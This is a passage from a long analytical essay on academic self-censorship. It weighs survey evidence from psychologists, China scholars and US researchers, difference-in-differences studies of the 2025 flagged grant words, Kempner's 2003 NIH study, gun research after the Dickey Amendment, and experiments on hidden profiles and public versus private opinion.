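For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who were more confident that the conclusion was true were more reluctant to say what they believed. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, where professors who doubted the claim were more reluctant. Only two of the 41 interviewees had named that claim as taboo, and Clark and colleagues think that denying it may be more dangerous than asserting it. If they are right, professors with the less welcome opinion were more reluctant to share it in all ten cases.

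When academics hold back their views, a field can look more united than it is. Imagine a conference where 50 psychologists think a conclusion is true and 50 think it is false. If 20 of the first group and 35 of the second are willing to say so, the audience hears 35 people reject the conclusion and 20 defend it. A graduate student in the audience could reasonably decide that the question is mostly settled, when the field is evenly split. The student hears a lopsided sample whatever the reason for the silence, even if the quiet psychologists are just shyer.

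If both sides of a debate were equally reluctant to state their views, audiences would hear fewer opinions, but in roughly the right proportions. The difference in reluctance between the sides is therefore more useful for judging a consensus than the average level, but most surveys report only the average.

The correlation between professors' confidence in a conclusion and their reluctance to share it ranged from 0.15 to 0.50 across the nine conclusions. At the weakest correlation, a professor whose confidence was one standard deviation above average (about 25 to 30 points) was only five or six points more reluctant to speak, which would hardly change what anyone hears at a conference. At the strongest, the difference was between 15 and 20 points, which might change it a good deal.

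The survey suggests that psychologists probably overestimate how widely their colleagues reject these conclusions. This is not evidence that the professors who stay quiet are right, since people with badly supported opinions also have good reason not to share them in front of experts. Whether psychologists should believe the conclusions depends on the research.

### From one in four to nine in ten

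The 2023 paper on censorship by Clark and colleagues cites a national survey of American faculty by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a group that campaigns for free speech. In the survey, 34% of faculty said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were "very" or "extremely" likely to self-censor in academic publications. Overall, 91% said they were at least somewhat likely to self-censor somewhere, whether in publications, meetings, talks or on social media.

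The last number is easy to quote but the least useful, because it counts a professor who is somewhat likely to leave a joke off social media together with one who withholds a finding. Of the three, the 25% is the most relevant to what a field knows, because it concerns publications and excludes people who are only somewhat likely to hold back. But those respondents were still predicting their own behavior. The 34% includes people who ignored the pressure, and perhaps some whose colleagues were giving them sensible advice.

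Actual punishment seems to be much rarer than fear of it. Between 4% and 11% of the faculty in the same survey said that they had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research. FIRE also keeps a list of attempts to get scholars punished for their teaching or scholarship. It had 486 cases between 2000 and June 2023, or about 20 a year in a country with hundreds of thousands of professors. The list includes only cases that FIRE hears about, and a private warning from a department chair would rarely be among them. Still, people who think that academics exaggerate the danger can cite these numbers.

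### Pressure from American governments

The main threat was colleagues in the psychology survey and state law or policy in the Ithaka S+R survey. In the Ithaka survey, 20% of respondents, and 29% of those in the 21 states with restrictive laws, said they avoided topics because of state law or policy. Researchers in education and nursing were the most likely to give this reason. The odds for education researchers were more than twice those for social scientists, and mathematicians had the lowest odds. This is roughly what one would expect if respondents were reporting a real effect, since laws about race and gender have little bearing on mathematics.

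The 29% probably overstates the laws' effect, though. The 21 states have a little under two fifths of the American population. If they supplied the same share of respondents, the overall figure of 20% implies that about 14% of researchers in the other states also said they avoided topics because of state law or policy. Some of them may have had other state policies in mind, or may have been worried about federal policy and chosen the closest available answer. Either way, the gap between the two groups of states, about 15 percentage points, is a better estimate of the laws' own effect.

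Ithaka also reports that 66% of researchers at public institutions in the restrictive states had their choice of topics or freedom of inquiry affected. Ithaka counted anyone who agreed with at least one of four statements. One was that they had avoided topics, another was that their state had passed laws limiting their ability to do research, and the other two were about looking for a different job. The 66% could therefore include researchers who disliked the law but carried on as before.

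*US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* (2026), by Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson in The Conversation, describes self-censorship in response to federal policy. They and their colleagues surveyed 280 scientists at 131 universities, drawn at random from a standing panel that covers fields such as biology, chemistry, computer science and public health. They asked what the scientists had done since January 2025 out of concern for their work or careers. More than a third had abandoned plans for research on one or more topics. Almost half had reframed topics, over half had reviewed or changed key words in proposals, and 43% had told students or collaborators to be careful what they said in public.

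A third is a lot for little more than a year, but fear is only part of the explanation. Just over half of these scientists also said their overall funding had fallen. A chemist who drops a project because the agency that would have funded it has lost interest might well describe this as concern about her career, though she would return to the project if someone else offered to pay. A chemist who could get the money but is afraid of attracting attention might well give the same reason.

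Political scientists gave a lower figure. The research group Bright Line Watch polled 760 of them in April 2025, and a fifth were avoiding certain research topics, according to Times Higher Education. Nearly two thirds were holding back from something, most often posting on social media and similar public communication. Among those who weren't US citizens, 78% were staying off social media, and many of them were worried about their immigration status. Their silence deprives the public of some expert commentary, but it needn't affect their research.

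### China specialists

The Chinese government can refuse visas to scholars who study China from abroad, close archives to them, and make trouble for the people they interview. For *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, Greitens and Truex (2019) surveyed 562 of these scholars in 2018, mostly in North America and Europe. About 9% said that in the previous ten years the authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for questioning. About 5% reported trouble getting a visa, and 26% of those who used archives had been refused access. Most (57%) reported no repressive experience, and the paper calls such experiences "rare but real".

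Caution was more widespread than repression. Two thirds of the scholars Greitens and Truex surveyed thought their research was sensitive, although about the same proportion had never had any direct indication of this. Over their careers, 49% had described a project in different terms while in China, 24% had shifted a project towards something less sensitive, and 15.5% had decided not to pursue one.

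About 70% agreed that self-censorship was a problem in their field. The gap between this and the 15.5% has at least two possible explanations. People may be more willing to admit a fault in their colleagues than in themselves, or a few well-known cases may have convinced people that the practice is common. A third of the sample knew someone who had dropped a project, but many of them could have meant the same person.

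Respondents also disagreed about what "self-censorship" means. Many said they kept quiet about certain things to protect informants who couldn't leave China, and considered this an ethical duty. One had decided not to do fieldwork in Xinjiang because it could put people there at risk, and asked, "Is this self-censorship?" Others saw nothing wrong with declining to write critical opinion pieces. All of them objected to changing the findings of academic work, but the survey didn't measure how often that happened.

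Some evidence suggests that outsiders exaggerate the problem. Only 20% of respondents rated political pressure from China as very important to their research and publications, compared with 41% for tenure and promotion demands and 35% for funding. Several pointed out that much of the published work on China is harshly critical of its government. In *Researching China in Hard Times* (2024), Truex went further and called the claim that the field as a whole was guilty of self-censorship a "false narrative." He has a fair point about the published work, but a respondent to his own survey had already noted its weakness: "What I can't know is how many pieces were never submitted for review."

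Truex also doubted that the 2018 results still held after the pandemic, new Chinese security laws and worsening relations with the United States. Ito, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, have since asked China specialists in Japan many of the same questions. In March 2025, 27% of their 362 respondents reported at least one incident while doing research, such as a cancelled interview or a closed archive. About 14% had made the focus or methods of their work less sensitive, and 10.5% had abandoned a project or publication. These figures are lower than those from 2018, but the Japanese sample includes many scholars of literature and philosophy, some of whom study ancient China and have less to fear.

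Rare punishments seem to have frightened many academics. Only 3% of the scholars in Japan had been physically threatened or temporarily detained. But China has detained several academics from Japanese universities since 2013, and 32% of the scholars said such cases had influenced their choice of topics at least to some degree. This weakens the argument that 20 FIRE cases a year are too few to matter, because one arrest can change the plans of hundreds of academics who read about it but never have any trouble themselves.

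Among those who supervised graduate students, 43% had encouraged them to take political sensitivity into account or to reconsider a topic because of it. The effects of this advice may not show up in surveys for years, or ever. A student who follows it and chooses a safer topic never starts a project that she later abandons, so she can truthfully tell a survey ten years later that she has avoided nothing.

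### Who answers

Four of these surveys asked about something close to the same act, giving up or avoiding a piece of research.

| Survey | Respondents | Share of those invited who answered | Period covered | Dropped or avoided research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ithaka S+R | 4,003 US researchers | About 3% | Past five years | 20% |
| The Conversation | 280 US scientists | Not given | Since January 2025 | Over a third |
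| Greitens and Truex | 562 China scholars outside mainland China | 29% | Whole career | 15.5% |
| Ito and colleagues | 362 China scholars in Japan | 63% | Whole career | 10.5% |

In the three surveys with a known response rate, the share who had dropped or avoided work falls as the response rate rises. Ito and colleagues warn that scholars with bad experiences may be more willing to take part, which would make surveys with few respondents overstate the problem. Three surveys of different people under different governments can't establish this, but it could easily happen. For example, if only 10% of the people on Ithaka's mailing list had avoided a topic, and 6% of those people answered the survey but only 2.7% of everyone else did, the response rate would be 3% and 20% of respondents would report avoiding a topic, twice the true share.

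The bias could also go the other way, because frightened people may not trust a stranger's promise of anonymity and those who left academia are no longer on the mailing lists. Clark and colleagues think their survey (which about 10% of those invited answered) may have undercounted belief in the taboo conclusions for this reason. They compared the sample with 300 randomly chosen members of the same faculties and found it similar in age, sex, rank and politics. This is somewhat reassuring, but a sample can match on all four and still include too many angry people or too few frightened ones. They suggest handing out unmarked paper forms at conferences and collecting them the next day in sealed envelopes, which might persuade both groups to answer.

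A large sample doesn't solve these problems. Ithaka's 4,003 responses make the random error tiny, but if the respondents were unrepresentative, even 40,000 responses would give the same wrong figure. Comparisons within a survey are safer, such as those between states with and without restrictive laws, or between professors who believe a conclusion and those who don't. Aggrieved people may be over-represented in both groups, in which case much of the bias cancels out.

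### How much knowledge is lost

Even a perfect survey of this kind would show only how many academics hold back, while a reader trying to correct for a censored literature needs to know what share of unwelcome results they withhold. In the earlier example of the 20 studies, the right conclusion depended on whether researchers withheld half or three quarters of the unwelcome ones. None of these surveys comes close to providing that figure, because a historian who dropped one article in thirty years would give the same answer as one who drops every awkward finding.

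A count of abandoned projects also doesn't show what would have happened to the work otherwise. Researchers often give up projects because they are bored or because somebody else got there first. Some of the projects they dropped out of fear would have failed anyway, and colleagues in safer positions may have carried out others. Kempner's survey of criticised grant holders has the same limitation. To find out what a field has lost, somebody has to compare what it published before and after the pressure began, as economists have started to do with the flagged words of 2025.

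Averages can also hide a serious loss in particular subjects. If 15% of China specialists each drop one project in a career of thirty, their field loses one project in 200, which nobody would notice. But the scholars in the 2018 survey who believed that China had banned them worked on human rights, Tibet, Taiwan, elite politics and the Mao period. If most of the dropped projects were on subjects like these, the field could know very little about Tibet even while producing 99.5% of the research it would otherwise have done.

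## What researchers stopped doing after political shocks

Comparing what researchers wrote before and after an event that made a subject dangerous may not show the effect of fear, because research constantly changes for other reasons, such as new data or fashion.

Economists often separate the effect of a political shock from broader trends by comparing people it threatened with similar people it threatened less, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of papers dealing with race fell from 16% to 10% at threatened universities after the event, and from 14% to 13% at other universities. The estimated effect is a drop of five percentage points, which is the six-point fall at threatened universities minus the one-point fall elsewhere. The subtraction removes any general loss of interest in race that affected both groups equally.

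The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Nobody can check this directly, but it is easier to believe if the groups moved together in earlier years. The method can also miss widespread self-censorship, because fear that affects both groups equally cancels out.

### The flagged words of 2025

In early 2025, US agencies flagged words including "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". Researchers did not automatically lose grants for using these words, but the press widely described the list as a ban. By January 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants.

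In February 2026, Rohner and colleagues released their first estimate of how economists reacted. They collected 14,412 working papers issued between 2020 and 2025 by two research networks, one American and one European. Economists circulate working papers before journals review them, so changes in these papers reflect authors' choices rather than editors'. The team searched the abstracts for 197 flagged terms. Many of these have non-political meanings in economics, where "equity" can mean shares and "bias" a statistical error, so the team used a language model to judge whether each use concerned gender, race or the environment. About 14% of the papers used at least one flagged term in such a context.

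The team then divided American universities into two groups by the share of their research spending that came from the NSF. In 2025 the share of papers with a flagged word in a sensitive context fell by 7.5 percentage points at the universities that relied more on the NSF, relative to the others. That is a large fall, since only about 15% of those universities' papers over the whole period contained such a word. When the team followed the same authors over time, the fall was 4.6 points. Papers that used flagged words about economic inequality, which was less of a political target, did not become rarer.

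But the more reliant group had only 1,623 papers, and the result depended on the language model's judgments. When Rohner and colleagues counted any flagged word regardless of context, the drop was 3.7 points and could easily have been due to chance. They expected this count to give a weaker result because technical uses of words like "bias" would dilute a real effect.

The November 2026 version almost doubled the sample to 28,081 papers, mostly by adding an open online archive, and covered the first half of 2026. Rohner and colleagues also sorted universities by their reliance on all federal research money rather than NSF money alone. They found the 2.5-point fall mentioned earlier, a third of the first estimate. Because they changed several things at once, it is hard to say why the figure shrank. Economists may care more about the NSF than about, say, the Department of Defense, in which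 case the new grouping mixes economists who felt threatened with others who did not. The first estimate may also have been partly luck.

To see how easily chance could produce the new result, the researchers shuffled the labels "more dependent" and "less dependent" among universities 100,000 times. About 4.5% of the shuffles gave a gap as large as the real one. When they classified each author by university instead of classifying each paper by its whole team, the fall was only 1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some economists likely held back, but the effect was probably much smaller than the first estimate.

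### Fear or lost money

To separate fear from lost funding, Rohner and colleagues removed every paper that mentioned NSF funding in its acknowledgments, and the estimate barely changed (from 7.1 to 7.3 points in the sample for this test). In the later version, the effect also remained when they removed papers that mentioned any federal agency. The government had no control over the wording of papers it hadn't funded, so their authors presumably made the changes themselves.

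Economists also had little federal money to lose. Only 6.5% of the American papers in the larger sample acknowledged the NSF, and more than half of the universities had no recorded federal spending on economics research.

The fall in unfunded papers is good evidence against the simplest funding explanation, but an economist without a grant may still want one next year. If she drops a project on gender because she thinks no agency will pay for follow-up work, that is close to ordinary grant-seeking. The February version stated that self-censorship was the only possible explanation for the fall. By November, Rohner and colleagues said only that the pattern "points toward" self-censorship.

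University administrators may have applied pressure too. More than half of the universities in the sample had closed diversity offices, removed language from websites or taken similar steps. Controlling for these steps did not change the estimate, though public records would not show a dean's private advice. The team also looked at 53 universities that announced hiring freezes, layoffs or cuts to doctoral admissions because of lost federal funding. Flagged words did not become rarer after a university's own announcement, so economists seem to have reacted more to national news than to funding problems at their own universities.

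### Did the subjects change or only the words?

In July 2026, Marginal Revolution's *A natural experiment in economics* quoted an abstract from an interim version of the study, which described the changes as "not simply semantic". The evidence in the November version is weaker than that description suggests. About half of the fall came from papers whose central question was gender, race or the environment, but neither that half nor the rest is distinguishable from zero on its own. An economist who still studies the gender pay gap but removes every flagged word from her abstract also drops out of this count, as if she had abandoned the subject.

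Rohner and colleagues therefore used a language model to classify every abstract again by subject, without the list. This made little difference for gender and race, because 85% of the papers on those subjects had used a flagged word in that context before 2025. For the environment, the figure was only 25%. Use of flagged environmental words fell by one point at the more dependent universities relative to the others, but the share of papers about the environment barely changed.

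The likely reason is that an economist can write about carbon taxes without using a flagged word, but can hardly write about discrimination against women without using "discrimination" or "women". If so, the more of a subject's ordinary vocabulary a list flags, the more pressure it puts on that subject. The numbers are small, though, as only 44 papers from the more dependent universities used a flagged word about the environment from 2025 onwards.

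The share of American papers on the environment did fall by about three percentage points relative to the British share, and the fall was about as large at universities that depended less on federal money. This may be an example of the shared effect that difference-in-differences cancels out. American economists in general may have moved away from the subject, out of fear or for some other reason that didn't apply in Britain.

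### What funders refused and what applicants withheld

Working papers are useful evidence because the government doesn't edit them. Grant summaries are harder to interpret, since a missing word may be the choice of the applicant, the funder or both.

In March 2025, the NIH told staff to have "the DEI language removed" from grants that mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion but did not support such activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 5,461 continuing grants whose 2024 summaries contained the kinds of terms the government was screening for. A year later, about 40% of the summaries had lost every such term, compared with fewer than 0.1% over the previous year. The longer the NIH delayed a renewal, the more likely the terms were to disappear. Most of this was probably compliance with the agency's demands rather than self-censorship, although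 the records do not show who made each edit.

Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group. In 49, the stated aims or something else central to the study had also changed. Records of clinical trials changed less. Projects whose summaries dropped a group registered new trials naming that group about as often as projects with unchanged summaries. Among existing trials, 7 of 45 removed the group from their eligibility rules, compared with 5 of 105 where the summary was unchanged, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. It is too early to know how much of the research changed along with its description.

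Rewording did not save every project. Officials terminated 47% of grants that named sexual and gender minorities, compared with 5% of all grants, though most of those terminations were later listed as possibly reversed. Xie and colleagues conclude that in this case the government was targeting the people studied rather than the vocabulary.

The phrase "climate change" appeared in the titles or abstracts of 889 NSF grants in 2023 and 148 in 2025, according to the environmental news outlet Grist. Grist described this as a 77% fall, but its figures give 83%. "Extreme weather" became more common over the same period, which suggests that some applicants swapped one phrase for the other.

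These counts include only grants the NSF approved, so they can't show how much of the fall was due to applicants. The count would have dropped from 889 to about 148 if half as many applicants had used the phrase and the NSF had approved a third as large a share of their proposals. It would have dropped by the same amount if applicants had changed nothing and the NSF had approved one sixth as many proposals. Telling these cases apart would require the rejected applications, which the NSF does not publish.

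Hiar (2025) reported that the Trump administration had pulled funding from at least 60 climate-related NSF projects by May 2025. Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, told Grist that he now writes "weather extremes" in his proposals and has seen grants that are obviously about climate change "get through with no problem". He had resisted colleagues who wanted to avoid the phrase "climate change", but gave in because a grant can decide whether a graduate student gets paid.

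Part of the fall may also reverse an earlier adjustment. Ford's team applied for a grant in late 2024 and included a line about talking to a diverse group of farmers, as the funder then wanted. Four months later, the NSF asked them to remove it and promise to talk to "all American farmers". The share of new NIH grants with a flagged term had risen from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024, and Xie and colleagues found much of the same rise when they followed individual researchers. If some applicants had added these words to please one administration, removing them to please the next did little harm to science.

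Grant applicants may soon have more reason to guess what politicians want. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would give political appointees the power to approve scientific grants. Eos reported that the proposal drew more than 340,000 public comments.

### Scientists whose grants survived

Kempner's study of the 2003 NIH controversy is useful because none of the researchers lost a grant, so lost grants can't explain any later change in their work. The controversy began in July, when Representative Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five grants, four of them on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected his amendment by two votes. In October, the NIH received a much longer list of grants. Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists involved, then sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 replied.

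Besides the half who removed words, 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and 7% had reframed them. One researcher switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying married heterosexual couples. Another added abstinence to a study despite believing that research had shown it did not work. This is arguably worse than dropping the study, because it spends public money on something the scientist expects to fail. The avoided subjects included abortion, condom use, childhood sexual abuse and adolescent sexual health.

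Four of the 82 changed their careers. Two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country, and one left academic research. The attack made others more determined, and some of them called their place on the list a "badge of honor".

Fifty-five percent of the scientists thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only 34% thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner's explanation is that they trusted their self-censorship to protect them. All but eight had already applied to the NIH again.

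Kempner had no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list. She did ask specifically about changes due to the controversy, but her figures can't be adjusted for the rate at which scientists usually drop projects. Those who replied may also have been the most affected. If none of the 80 who didn't reply had dropped a study, the true share would be about 9% rather than 17%. But scientists who weren't on the list had read about it too, and Kempner's figures leave out anything they gave up.

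Seniority did not seem to protect people. Kempner found no clear difference between researchers who censored themselves and those emboldened by the attack, though her sample was small. Rohner and colleagues also found no difference between junior and senior economists. Both results fit the survey in which tenured psychologists were as reluctant to speak as untenured ones.

People may hold back even when they have no grant or career to protect. In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a vast scale. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that views of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism dropped after the news and then kept declining. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so this looks like a pure chilling effect. One objection is that the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably sent many people to such articles,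 and interest would have faded by the summer anyway. With only 48 articles, a single news story can also change the total considerably. Penney measured what the public read, which is only loosely related to what researchers study.

### Gun research after 1996

The Dickey Amendment barred the CDC from promoting gun control, and researchers can follow its effects on gun violence research over decades rather than months. The best-known estimate of the damage is in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (Stark and Shah, 2017), which used the 30 leading causes of death in the United States to work out how research funding and publications usually rise with the number of people a cause kills. Given its death rate, gun violence was expected to receive $1.4 billion in federal research money between 2004 and 2015, but it received $22 million, or 1.6%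 of that. It had 1,738 publications, or 4.5% of the expected 38,897.

Critics objected to one comparison, that guns killed about as many people as sepsis but gun research received 0.7% as much funding. Doctors often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis. The death certificates that Stark and Shah used recorded 391,000 sepsis deaths over eleven years, while another CDC estimate was 168,000 to 381,000 in a single year. Stark told The Trace (2017) that if he rewrote the paper, he might emphasise car crashes instead, because nobody disputes those figures. Crashes killed slightly more people than guns and were the subject of 44,710 publications, about 26 times as many as guns.

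The comparison with cars is still valid despite the criticism, but it does not show the amendment's effect. Stark and Shah looked only at the years after 1996, and gun research may have been small relative to gun deaths before then as well. In their results, falls received even less money relative to deaths than guns did, although Congress had passed no amendment about falls. American agencies have long spent little on injuries in general. The missing $1.4 billion therefore measures neglect, and only an unknown part of it is due to politics.

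Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues compared research on guns and young people with research on other leading causes of death in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*. According to Stark and Shah's summary, publications on guns still increased between 1991 and 2010, but less than expected.

Lin and colleagues counted 38 publications with funding from federal health agencies for 1985 to 1996, and 145 for 1997 to 2013. This supports John Lott's complaint that people exaggerate the collapse, though older papers may have been less likely to name their funders. His complaint is also supported by the fact that Congress did not extend language similar to the CDC's to the NIH until about 2011. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* shows a decade-long decline across the clinical, life and social sciences. That could mean that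 political pressure deterred researchers well beyond the CDC's grant holders, or that interest faded for another reason, such as the steep fall in gun murders in the 1990s.

Events after the Sandy Hook school shooting suggest that lack of money limited firearm research at least as much as fear did. In January 2013, President Obama clarified that the amendment did not forbid research and directed the health agencies to sponsor it. According to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, the NIH then funded three studies explicitly about firearm injury. Much larger sums arrived only after Congress set money aside. From 2020 to 2022, the NIH and CDC together awarded about $50 million a year, by Lin and colleagues' figures, more than twice the total Stark and Shah had found for 2004 to 2015. If misunderstanding of the law had been the main obstacle, the clarification should have achieved more. But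 fear of Congress may be one reason the agencies did not find the money elsewhere in their budgets.

It is hard to say which policy questions would have been answered without the amendment. A National Research Council panel reviewed the evidence in 2005 and could not determine whether laws allowing people to carry concealed guns raised or lowered crime. But researchers, including Lott, had studied that question intensively and still disagreed, so more money might not have settled it. The causes of racial disparities in shootings are a better candidate. The review *Racism and racial disparities in firearm violence* attributes significant gaps in the research to the amendment.

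Researchers probably also ran fewer experiments, which are expensive but often the best way to learn whether a programme prevents shootings. Criminal justice funding continued, but none of the 60 publications Lin and colleagues found with such funding was an experiment, compared with 27 of the 526 with health funding.

The revival may not last. Lin and colleagues called federal support "precarious" in February 2026 and mentioned proposals to end it. In *Urge Congress to support funding for gun violence prevention research*, the American Public Health Association has been asking the public to lobby Congress for the 2027 funding.

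### Lost words, lost topics and lost fields

When a researcher changes only the wording, the knowledge still exists, but other people may not find it. The NIH calculates its spending on each subject with software that reads grant summaries. Xie and colleagues found that 99.4% of continuing minority health projects with unchanged summaries stayed in that category, compared with 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. These relabelled projects made up about a fifth of the apparent fall in minority health funding in their sample. The official totals therefore overstate how much research stopped. Xie and colleagues could partly correct the error because they had the old summaries and the trial records, so this kind of loss is often recoverable.

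How much is lost when researchers drop a topic depends on whether someone else takes it up. A British economist can use public data to take up a dropped study of American pay gaps, perhaps with a delay of only a few months. The scientists in Kempner's study were probably harder to replace, because their work required large federal grants and years of access to people who distrust officials. None of the studies of political shocks has traced how many dropped projects other people completed, so the size of this loss is unknown.

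Even a generous funder can't quickly make up for a field that never formed, as the fragmented data on gun injuries showed after 2020. Deaths on American roads fell dramatically over three decades, thanks to measures such as seat belts, air bags and highway dividers, and Stark told The Trace that he thought more research could reduce gun deaths in the same way. He may be too optimistic, since Americans disagree about guns far more than about seat belts.

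This loss is also the hardest to measure. Kempner could write to 162 scientists because they already had grants and their names were on a list. Nobody has a list of the students who would have become gun researchers in the late 1990s but studied something else.

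## Experiments on withheld views and on ways to recover them

In an experiment, the researcher hands out the facts, so she knows exactly which ones a group could have used but didn't. Nobody can list the facts that a real research field failed to learn because its members were afraid. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind since the 1980s, mostly with students. More recently, economists have tested whether people express different views when others may see them.

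### Facts that stay with one person

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students in groups of four to choose a student body president from three imaginary candidates. Of the 16 facts about Candidate A, eight were good, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good facts, four bad and eight neutral.

In some groups every member read all the facts, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and no two members read the same two. Together the four students still had the complete files, and the experimenters had warned them that each might know different things, but only 18% of these groups chose A. Psychologists call this setup a *hidden profile*, because no member can see the best option without learning what the others know.

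The candidate with the most support before discussion nearly always won. All seven groups that chose A despite the scattered facts had started with at least two members who preferred him. Afterwards, students in the groups with scattered facts remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had already read those points. They didn't remember significantly more of his bad points, which they could have learned from one another.

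Part of the reason is that a fact known to more members has more chances to be mentioned. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knows, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to argue for the candidate they already like.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with scattered facts were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had every fact, and they mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones (a difference of two standard deviations). In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and decision quality depended only on how much unshared information the groups discussed.

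The students in these experiments had no reason to fear praising candidate A, yet their groups still failed. The experiments therefore show that groups decide worse when members don't share what they know, but not why people keep facts to themselves. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008), even groups offered money for picking the best candidate picked that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

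The cost also depends on which facts are missing. If Stasser and Titus had given each student a fair mixture of A's good and bad points, most students would probably have preferred A from the start, and the missing facts would have mattered little. Instead, everyone read the facts that made A look bad, but only one student read each fact that made him look good. Fear can divide a field's knowledge in a similar way, since people freely share welcome findings and keep unwelcome ones to themselves, as Joshi's dam engineers did. But the drop from 83% to 18% is not an estimate of the damage that fear does to a science, because a scientific field has years to correct its mistakes and the students had only one meeting.

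Some of this damage would remain even if a field's members stopped being afraid. People cling to their first preference, and later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would get a hidden profile wrong even if every relevant fact came out. Knowing one another seems to help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify a suspect from a set of clues. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. Groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had some clues the others lacked, because they pooled what they knew, while strangers just added up their opinions.

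### What students say when others may see it

To study the fear directly, the economist Luca Braghieri surveyed undergraduates at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses for *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024). The students rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed with statements on sensitive subjects such as reparations for slavery, illegal immigration and the removal of Confederate statues. They also rated some less sensitive statements, for example that the United States should abolish the penny.

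Braghieri promised a random half of the students that their answers would be anonymous. He told the others that he would share their individual answers with about 200 students at the same university, and that they needn't give their names because the laboratory already had them. In San Diego the next screen showed the student's own first and last name. This implied, without saying so outright, that other students would see who had said what.

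Across 1,699 students in three waves, when students thought others might see their answers, those answers were about 0.13 standard deviations closer to the view more acceptable on campus. On a typical statement, this is a shift of about 0.2 points on the 0 to 10 scale. Answers to the dull questions hardly changed. The 2021 draft, which used only the first wave, found a shift of 0.24 standard deviations, so the shift in the later waves must have been much smaller, probably around 0.1.

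If every student added two points to her real opinion, listeners could correct for the shift by subtracting two. But if half of the students add four points and the other half add nothing, a student who says 8 may believe 8 or 4, and listeners can't tell which. Much of the information disappears because students shift their answers by different amounts, even though they still give different answers, whereas in Morris's model it disappears because every honest adviser gives the same advice.

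To measure the loss, Braghieri checked how well the answers predicted things he could observe. One was whether a student identified as a Democrat. Another was whether the student had agreed, before hearing anything about publicity or anonymity, to give part of a possible $100 prize to Athlete Ally, which campaigns for transgender women to compete in women's sports. If one Democrat and one other student were picked at random, a guess based on their private answers would identify the Democrat 82% of the time, and a guess based on their public answers 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For telling a donor from a non-donor by their views on transgender athletes, the figures were 83% and 73%.

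Braghieri also used a standard measure, mutual information, which is how much hearing a student's answer reduces uncertainty about her party or donation. By this measure, public statements were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university. Average opinion on campus looked nearly the same in public as in private, with a difference of only 0.13 standard deviations, but it was harder to tell who believed what. Independents and Republicans shifted their answers more in public than Democrats did, so the campus also looked more united than it was.

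These results come from an online survey of students at two left-leaning universities, and professors with careers to protect might change their answers in public more or less than the students did. Braghieri also measured whether students said what they believed, not whether their beliefs were accurate. Whether the government should pay reparations is partly a question of values, and the students' private answers may have been no better informed than their public ones.

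### Whether listeners allow for the pressure

Braghieri then asked 656 other San Diego students to predict the first group's answers, with a chance of a bonus for accuracy. When he didn't mention social pressure, they tended to take the public answers at face value. When he asked them to infer private opinions from the public answers, they tended to overestimate how much people had changed their answers in public. In an earlier version in Santa Barbara, he showed students two examples of public answers alongside the private average, and they got the averages about right.

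Most of the Santa Barbara students, however, did not realize that how much people changed their stated views in public depended on political affiliation. The most common belief was that white and male students changed theirs more. As a result, the Santa Barbara students greatly overestimated how much public agreement with certain statements revealed about a speaker's politics.

This is evidence against the idea that people can correct for pressure just by trusting a consensus less when they know that dissent is risky. The students seem to have gone from making no allowance for pressure to making too much. But two examples were enough to correct their averages, which suggests that even a small confidential poll of a field could help outsiders a good deal.

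*Virtue Signals* (Angeli and Lowe, 2022) studied academics instead of students. Angeli and Lowe emailed 11,450 American academics as an invented student asking to meet about graduate study, and varied whether the student's name sounded Black or White. Academics who had never tweeted in support of racial justice were 5.3 percentage points less likely to agree to meet a Black student than a White one, while those who had were 1.9 points more likely. So academics' public statements did help predict their private behavior, even on a subject where some views are much safer to express than others.

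The exception was the period just after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, when academics were under the most pressure to say something. Once Angeli and Lowe took account of the same person's tweets from some months later, tweets from those weeks predicted almost nothing about how an academic treated Black students. They didn't assign anyone to tweet at a particular time, so the pressure may not be the only explanation. But one would expect this pattern from Braghieri's results, and it suggests that people can learn more from what experts say in quiet times than at the height of a controversy. Angeli and Lowe also asked 1,752 graduate students to guess the results. Their guesses were fairly close on average, but about half the students thought the tweets were nearly worthless as a guide to behaviour.

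### A reason that others can see

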